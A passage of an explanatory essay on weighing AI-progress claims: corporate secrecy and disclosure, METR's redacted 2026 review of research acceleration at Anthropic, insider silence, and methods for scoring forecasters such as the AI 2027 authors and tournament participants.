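3. Investors now know that a silent lab is worth between 0 and 50, and value it at 25.
4. Labs worth between 25 and 50 therefore disclose too, which lowers the value of a silent lab to 12.5.

This continues until every lab has a reason to speak except one worth 0. The argument works only if investors know that the lab has the information and wonder why it isn't sharing it.

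It also requires disclosure to be harmless to the lab. If disclosing lowers a lab's value by 20 points, a lab worth t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent when t − 20 equals t/2, the average value of the labs below it. That gives t = 40, so labs worth less than 40 stay silent and investors value them at 20. Silence still lowers investors' estimate of a lab, but by less than it would if disclosure were harmless.

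Disclosing a secret probably hurts an AI lab more when the secret is important, since rivals gain more from copying a breakthrough than a minor improvement. Suppose labs worth up to 70 lose nothing by disclosing, while better labs lose 60 points. Even a lab worth 100 would be left with only 40, less than the 47 or so at which investors value a silent lab. The best labs therefore stay silent along with the worst, and only those worth between about 47 and 70 disclose. Since 47 is close to the average of 50 for all labs, investors learn almost nothing from a lab's silence.

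The likelihood ratio from the first section also applies to silence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has sharply sped up a company's research, then learns that the company keeps its data on research speed secret. The probabilities below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of secrecy if research has sped up | Chance of secrecy if it has not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
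|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and would please investors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | about 5% |
| The data would help rivals | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 39% |
| The data would reveal something dangerous | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | about 46% |
| Lawyers advise saying nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |

The last situation can easily arise when a company is preparing to sell shares, because US law then restricts what it can say, whether the news is good or bad. A listener who has no idea which of the four situations applies can average them. The chance of secrecy is then 0.675 if research has sped up and 0.7 if it has not, so secrecy leaves the listener's estimate of the chance that research has sped up at about 29%, almost the same as before.

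### What METR saw at Anthropic

A company can avoid this problem by showing its evidence to an outsider who then reports on it. Anthropic did this with METR from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also examined internal data on test scores, headcount, the use of AI and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model).

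The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

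METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old speed without the extra help from AI.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true, it would be odd for the company to be improving its models only twice as fast. The employees may be overestimating, or much of their extra output may not speed up the slowest parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

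METR also had data on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who had only the public models could reasonably have thought progress was steadier than it was. This problem may get worse, since most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their most advanced models for internal use.

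### What the redactions reveal

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

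Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He said that the material was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but a company about to sell shares might also want to hide signs that its progress would soon slow.

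That is less likely because METR, with its access, saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months. But METR wasn't confident, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times when Anthropic gave it more detail. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the redacted evidence makes an even stronger case for rapid progress. He may be reading too much into it, since METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

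An outsider therefore has to rely on one well-informed source. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which gives the estimate more weight. But METR exists because people worry about dangerous AI, and it would have attracted less attention if it had found that nothing had changed. The many newspapers that repeated the estimate add no evidence, because none of them saw the data.

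Companies can also keep their doubts secret. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

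METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who assume that AI companies always exaggerate their progress would have made the wrong correction here. A company may want investors to think its research is fast but also want to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy.

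### How secrecy misled outsiders about compute

Late in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures that labs normally keep secret. They covered pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to below 0.8 for recent models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but argues that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures.

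Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that other labs' figures were not available at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the equivalent curves for Claude. This looks a little like the process Grossman and Milgrom described, in which one company's disclosure makes its rival's silence look worse. But Kaplan also needed the data to argue against OpenAI's proposal to use this measure as a speed limit for the industry.

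Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report. In the post itself, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders had been guessing from what they could see, such as how many chips a company had and how good its models were.

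Errors of this kind affect forecasts of AGI. Suppose outsiders think a model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train when it took 10^26. They will credit computing power with progress that came from better methods, and miss a fivefold gain in efficiency. If they expect AI to stall when companies run short of chips or electricity, they will probably predict the stall too early. In this case, Anthropic's secrecy had concealed a strength. Kaplan had some incentive to say so, since investors like efficient companies, but his statement fits METR's finding that compute did not drive the recent acceleration.

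An accurate disclosure can also mislead if it covers only part of the work. The figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models were improving quickly in 2025, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Anyone who had seen only these figures then might have concluded that the company was stuck. Similarly, in Kaplan's comparison, OpenAI's o3 was slightly worse than GPT-4.5 at predicting text but scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

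### What insiders are free to say

Employees might reveal what a company won't, but only if they can afford the financial risk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking other departing staff to sign the agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign, and that those who signed could not even mention that it existed. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed not to have known that the terms included this threat. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce those terms.

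Until then, outsiders had no way to know that the silence of OpenAI's former staff was very weak evidence that they had few complaints. Some of them had signed away the right to complain, and the agreement itself was secret.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety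 concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can punish leaks for good reasons or use a rule against them to get rid of critics. But the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the effect on them depends on what they believe happened.

That caution can greatly reduce what a listener learns from silence. Imagine ten employees who might have seen something alarming. If they have, each has a 40% chance of speaking out when they feel safe and a 10% chance when they fear for their jobs. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, in the first case and 0.9^10, or about 35%, in the second. Silence is therefore very reassuring when employees feel safe, but only mildly so when they are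 afraid. In practice the decisions are not independent, since colleagues watch what happens to whoever speaks first.

### Are the people closest to a technology less certain about it?

Even insiders who speak freely may be too sure of themselves. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, examined how certain people were about the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. He argued that the engineers and scientists who produced the evidence were fairly uncertain, because they knew how many assumptions it depended on. The most confident people were committed to the missile programme and used its figures, but had not produced them. People who opposed the programme, or who preferred a rival weapon such as the bomber, were very uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from producing the evidence, the committed users form a dip, which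 MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

In AI, the people in the trough might be investors, sales staff and executives who no longer do research. They see a lab's results but not the failed experiments or the arguments about what the results mean. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, a listener should trust a hesitant researcher over a confident executive at the same company. McCandlish's statement fits this to some extent. He leads much of Anthropic's safety work, and he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

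The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen objected that makers can be overconfident too. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), she spent years among American climate modellers. Some had become attached to their models and at times spoke of the results almost as if they were observations. They also had reasons to play down weaknesses in public, including the need for funding. Scientists who worked mainly with weather observations were often more alert to the models' faults. Lahsen also questioned MacKenzie's division between makers and users. A climate model is so large that each modeller builds a small part and relies on colleagues for the rest, which makes each of them both a maker and a user.

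The same is true of anyone who works on a large AI model. An engineer may know every weakness of the training data but trust another team's test results completely. The employees who said they were 12 times as productive were among the people closest to the technology and were probably too confident. Access helps people know more but doesn't guarantee they will judge their own work well. Lahsen's findings suggest also asking people with relevant expertise who did not build the system, as long as they can see enough of it.

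### Who outside has seen the evidence?

When a company makes a claim based on secret results, a listener can ask who outside the company has seen them, on what terms, and whether that person could have published the opposite conclusion. The answers can differ even for the same two organisations, as they did in METR's three recent reviews for Anthropic, each of which had different terms. METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) gives the September terms, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the October ones.

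| METR's review | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, on the model Claude Opus 5.5 | Evidence that included ten business days of testing the model | Could review and edit METR's draft, though METR approved the final version |
| October 2026, on the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could block publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
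| November 2026, on the speed of research | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact anything that wasn't public, and removed most of the key evidence |

In the review where METR saw the most evidence, it had the least freedom to publish it. This trade-off is common because companies will show more to people who can't disclose it. A reader of the October review could follow most of METR's reasoning, but METR had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account.

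The best sign that a reviewer could publish a contrary finding is that it has already done so. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic still gave METR much greater access a few months later.

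METR has stakes too. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

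METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. Outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for how much of its computing power goes to safety.

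## Scoring a speaker's past predictions

Anyone can check a speaker's past predictions without a company's permission. But the checker chooses which predictions to count and how to interpret them, and those choices can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

### How Tetlock's experts explained their misses

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how much respected Cold War analysts disagreed about how the conflict was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how Tetlock collected testable political and economic predictions and waited for the outcomes. Tetlock's 284 experts gave probabilities on questions such as whether a ruling party would lose power. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists did barely better than chance, and worse than simple rules that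 assumed recent trends would continue.

Tetlock borrowed the names for two styles of thinking from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big theory and were confident in it, while "foxes" combined several ideas and changed their minds more easily. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. In AI, someone who expects more computing power to solve every problem is a hedgehog, and so is someone who answers every new result by saying that the model doesn't really understand.

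Experts whose forecasts failed seldom concluded that their theory was wrong. They said that the conditions they had assumed never came about, that something unforeseeable had intervened, that the event had nearly happened, or that it would still happen later. Some said they had erred on the safer side. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Hedgehogs were more prone to these responses than foxes.

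Some of these excuses are sound. If someone predicts AGI by 2028 unless governments intervene, and governments do intervene, the prediction has not failed. But Tetlock's experts mostly made such excuses after wrong predictions, and hardly ever asked whether their correct ones had been lucky. Fair scoring therefore requires deciding what counts as a correct prediction before anyone knows who will benefit.

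### Before looking at the outcomes

The first step is to collect all the speaker's predictions over some period, including the dull ones, because otherwise an admirer and a critic could each pick the prediction that suited them. In February 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could automate coding, the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to exist, was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 in April, and by August it was November 2027.

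Next, the checker records when the speaker made each prediction, the event, the deadline and the probability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Eli Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Reporting only "2030" would hide how unsure he was. When a speaker says only that something is "likely", the checker can score the prediction once as 60% and once as 90% to see whether the result changes much.

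The third step is to decide how to read vague wording. Before the deadline, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set its own precise criteria for the "powerful AI" that Anthropic had predicted, and put the chance of meeting them in time at about 6%. Anthropic might reasonably object to a critic's criteria, so it is better if both sides agree on them, but choosing them before the deadline is still much fairer than choosing them afterwards.

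Forecasters can find their own wording unclear. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster decided the prediction had failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than it had seemed. A prediction like this should specify whether a journal must accept the paper and how much human help the AI may have.

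Predictions whose deadlines have not passed should stay open. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts, left open his prediction of AGI by 2027, which still had 18 months to run.

### Choosing a score and a baseline

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for someone who is always certain and right to 1 for someone who is always certain and wrong. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

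Forecasters can expect their best Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They can achieve this just by knowing how often events happen overall. Suppose 20 of 100 events happen. Someone who says 20% for every event is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Someone else says 80% for 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen. This second person is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.07, because they could tell which events were more likely.

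The last step is to compare the speaker's score with a baseline. A simple baseline is a forecast that the recent trend will continue, based only on data available at the time. If a test score has risen by 15 points a year for three years, correctly predicting another 15 points takes no special insight.

Forecasters' scores are also hard to compare when they answered different questions, because some questions are much easier than others. Harford describes this problem in ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasters. Its superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the project has to estimate how hard each set is.

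### Wrong, or only late?

Suppose two speakers forecast the same five events. The optimist gives each a 0.9 chance of happening within two years, and the sceptic gives each 0.2. By the deadline, one has happened. Their Brier scores are:

- Optimist: (0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 5 = 0.65
- Sceptic: (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 5 = 0.16

The optimist has done much worse than someone who said 50% every time. The sceptic is perfectly calibrated, since one in five of the events happened.

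A year later, all five have happened. If each speaker had given the same probabilities as before for this later date, the optimist would score 0.1², or 0.01, and the sceptic 0.8², or 0.64.

A pass-or-fail count at the first deadline puts the sceptic well ahead, but measuring how many years each forecast was off could easily favour the optimist. If the optimist expected the events to take two years, the sceptic expected ten, and most took three, the optimist was off by one year on most of them and the sceptic by seven. The more useful measure depends on the decision. A company choosing software for the next two years would have done better to listen to the sceptic, but a student planning a forty-year career would have done better to listen to the optimist.

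The example is a little unfair to the sceptic, because most people would give a higher probability for a later date. If the sceptic had said 0.2 for two years and 0.6 for three, they would have scored 0.16 both times. Speakers who give probabilities for several dates are therefore much easier to judge. When speakers give only one date and excuse a miss by saying the event will still happen, we can at least measure the delay.

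### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

The best-known attempt to measure delay in AI forecasts concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later than the scenario's.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It used a pace multiplier, the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. For example, if the scenario predicted that a test score would rise by 20 points in six months and the rise took eight months, the multiplier would be 6/8, or 0.75.

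| Measure | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Length of coding tasks AI can do with 80% reliability | A curve that the authors later found contained an error | 0.66 times the pace of that curve, or 1.04 times that of a corrected one |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
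| Value of the leading AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | A growing speed-up from an early-2025 level that the authors later thought too high | Behind schedule |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run |

Overall, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* missed most clearly on the coding test. Its forecast was off by 10.5 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5.

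Other forecasters made a similar mistake. Respondents to the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% on this test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned, so *AI 2027* did comparatively well on revenue.

The 65% depends on how the authors combined their results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, but the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says in a footnote that seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors considered less central than what AI can do. For example, if those seven had a multiplier of 0.9 and four other categories had two predictions each at 0.5, the average would be 0.58 by category and 0.69 by prediction.

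A milestone that a scenario puts 24 months away would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, and 29 months at 84%. Both calculations assume a constant pace. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will speed up its own development, so a short delay before that speed-up begins could lead to a much longer delay afterwards.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that, with more data, the figure looked more like 75%. The full update in August gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from changes in the grading, since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped some older predictions. These included the mid-2025 test scores, which had counted against the scenario, but also the late-2025 predictions about computing power, some of which had probably counted in its favor.

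Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own predictions, and they gain influence if *AI 2027* looks accurate. Yet they publicised a score of 65% when they could have defended 75% or 84%. They also counted the low estimate for AI's effect on research, which one of them thought was arguably too harsh. This suggests that they tried to be fair, but they could still have missed their own mistakes. For example, in the written part of the scenario, developers "frequently" update their models, and the group judged that this had come true. One reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly training on new text, and would have given them a lower grade.

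Partial credit gives people who grade their own predictions even more discretion over the final score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded ten of its own predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count for half and 70% if they count in full. The report gives a reason for each verdict and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

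Outside graders are not always neutral either. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes a website whose creator has no connection with the people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The creator uses AI agents to gather evidence and personally approves each change of verdict, but also praises the scenario for identifying the forces behind current developments. Adding a grader who doubts the scenario would be a useful check.

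A pace multiplier also works only if events are moving in roughly the predicted direction. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI projects together under government control by mid-2026. The authors acknowledged in August that this did not seem to have happened, and it would make little sense to describe that as slow progress.

The comparison changed again in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to estimate that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. This put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure, after it had been well behind on a closely related one. Lifland and colleagues' own more recent forecasts also did badly. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. If the estimate is right, that model's Brier score on this question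 is above 0.92.

But the five-month lead rests on METR's very uncertain estimate and evidence Anthropic redacted, so a listener should put less weight on it than on the revenue or test results.

### How a good record can mislead

Fifteen related predictions can provide much less evidence than fifteen independent ones. If one new model raises the scores on five tests, someone who predicted all five increases has mostly been right about one thing. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent predictions by dividing the number of predictions, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With 15 predictions and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 15/8, or slightly less than two independent predictions.

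Counting the parts a forecast got right can also make it look much better than it was, because one wrong part can be enough to make it fail. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, on an influential earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get for the money, but she assumed that training methods would become 30% more efficient each year, when the figure was more like 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold one.

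Some speakers have good records because they were lucky. If 64 commentators answered six yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them would get all six right. Whoever predicts the fastest progress will look best after a year of surprisingly fast progress, even if their reasoning was bad. A good record is better evidence of skill if it includes both years when progress was faster than most people expected and years when it was slower.

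Definitions of AGI can also change. After OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, someone who had predicted AGI by 2026 could claim to have been right. That announcement would not be enough under the LEAP panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform most professionals in every desk job. The checker should use the definition the speaker gave when making the prediction, even if the speaker now prefers another.

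Forecasts of what AI can do should also be scored separately from forecasts of how society will respond. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans. A single score would hide that Hinton was more accurate about the technology than about the profession.

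*AI 2027* had the same problem with public attention. In August its authors called this their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase in attention to AI. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader replied that they should trust the survey over their own impressions, because they mostly hear from people who are interested in AI. One author agreed that such impressions are biased, but thought they should perhaps have left public attention out of the pace estimate, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

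## What the records of AI forecasters show

For most of AI's history, its best-known forecasters were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but they still could not when he died in 2001.

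Unlike earlier forecasters, most forecasters since about 2022, including some with excellent reputations, have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Forecasts of its effects on jobs have still often been premature.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists is a useful case because he has since explained what went wrong. The forecast failed even by his more cautious date of ten years. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the number of active US radiologists had grown by about 10% in a decade and that there was still a huge shortage.

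Hinton explained in a Big Technology interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), that he had overlooked how elastic demand for health care is. People use more of it when it gets cheaper. The radiologist's time is a large part of a scan's cost, so when AI helps radiologists work faster, scans get cheaper and hospitals do more of them. If AI doubled the number of scans a radiologist could read in a day and hospitals then did twice as many, they would need the same number of radiologists as before.

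Hinton also knew too little about radiologists' work. He based his picture of it on one former student, a doctor with a physics PhD who did not particularly like people and spent his days reading scans. Most radiologists do other things too, such as discussing treatment with patients. Hinton says he was "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

Neither of his reasons has anything to do with neural networks, though his long commitment to them may have made the forecast feel obvious to him. He misjudged hospitals, which were outside his expertise. Asking a few radiologists in 2016 how they spent their day might have exposed the mistake, but studying his motives would not have.

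### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison because everyone faced the same questions. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the two groups did.

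On AI, both did badly. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
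| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were still poor. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

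In climate technology, the specialists did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The specialists predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the machines removed 0.01 million.

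In both fields the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, but people who choose to work on a technology also tend to believe in it, and this alone would have produced both results.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than simple predictions that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue. The institute thinks this was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

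The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more worried about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the tournament supports neither the more worried participants nor the less worried ones. This is a weak test of who is right about AI, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with it, and someone can be good at forecasting hydrogen prices without understanding language models.

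### Todd's count of 18 months of forecasts

The tournament did not include the heads of AI companies. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, compared their forecasts and those of several other groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were almost the only ones who overestimated it, and in his view only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

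| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
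| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He did better on the length of software tasks, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seems on track.

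"Slightly" understates the leaders' error. If something promised in six months takes 18, progress has run at a third of the predicted pace. Todd's rule therefore implies that progress ran at between 0.33 and 1 times the pace the leaders predicted. By comparison, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a figure of 0.7 to 0.9 for *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme.

Todd has an interest in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now finds that the hype was nearly right. He is open about his misses, but two of his five formal forecasts failed because they underestimated the pace of progress. Those errors support his wider argument, so they are easier for him to admit than overestimates would be. He does say that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the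 leading companies by the end of 2026 might be too high.

His explanation for the slow forecasts is convincing, though. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the new trend leads to a test score of 60% and the old one to 20%, and both seem equally likely. A forecast of 40% then minimises the expected squared error, even though it is certain to be 20 points off. Someone who assumed the fast trend would continue would look more accurate today, but they would have taken a bigger risk.

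One group without access to the labs predicted some 2025 results almost exactly. Epoch AI analysed forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior and recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, but too low on computer hacking (62% against 82%) and on using ordinary computer programs (60% against about 73%). Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about AI.

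### The mathematics nobody expected

The largest errors were about mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. A year earlier, the estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The expected date moved slightly later while AI was improving, although different people may have answered each year.

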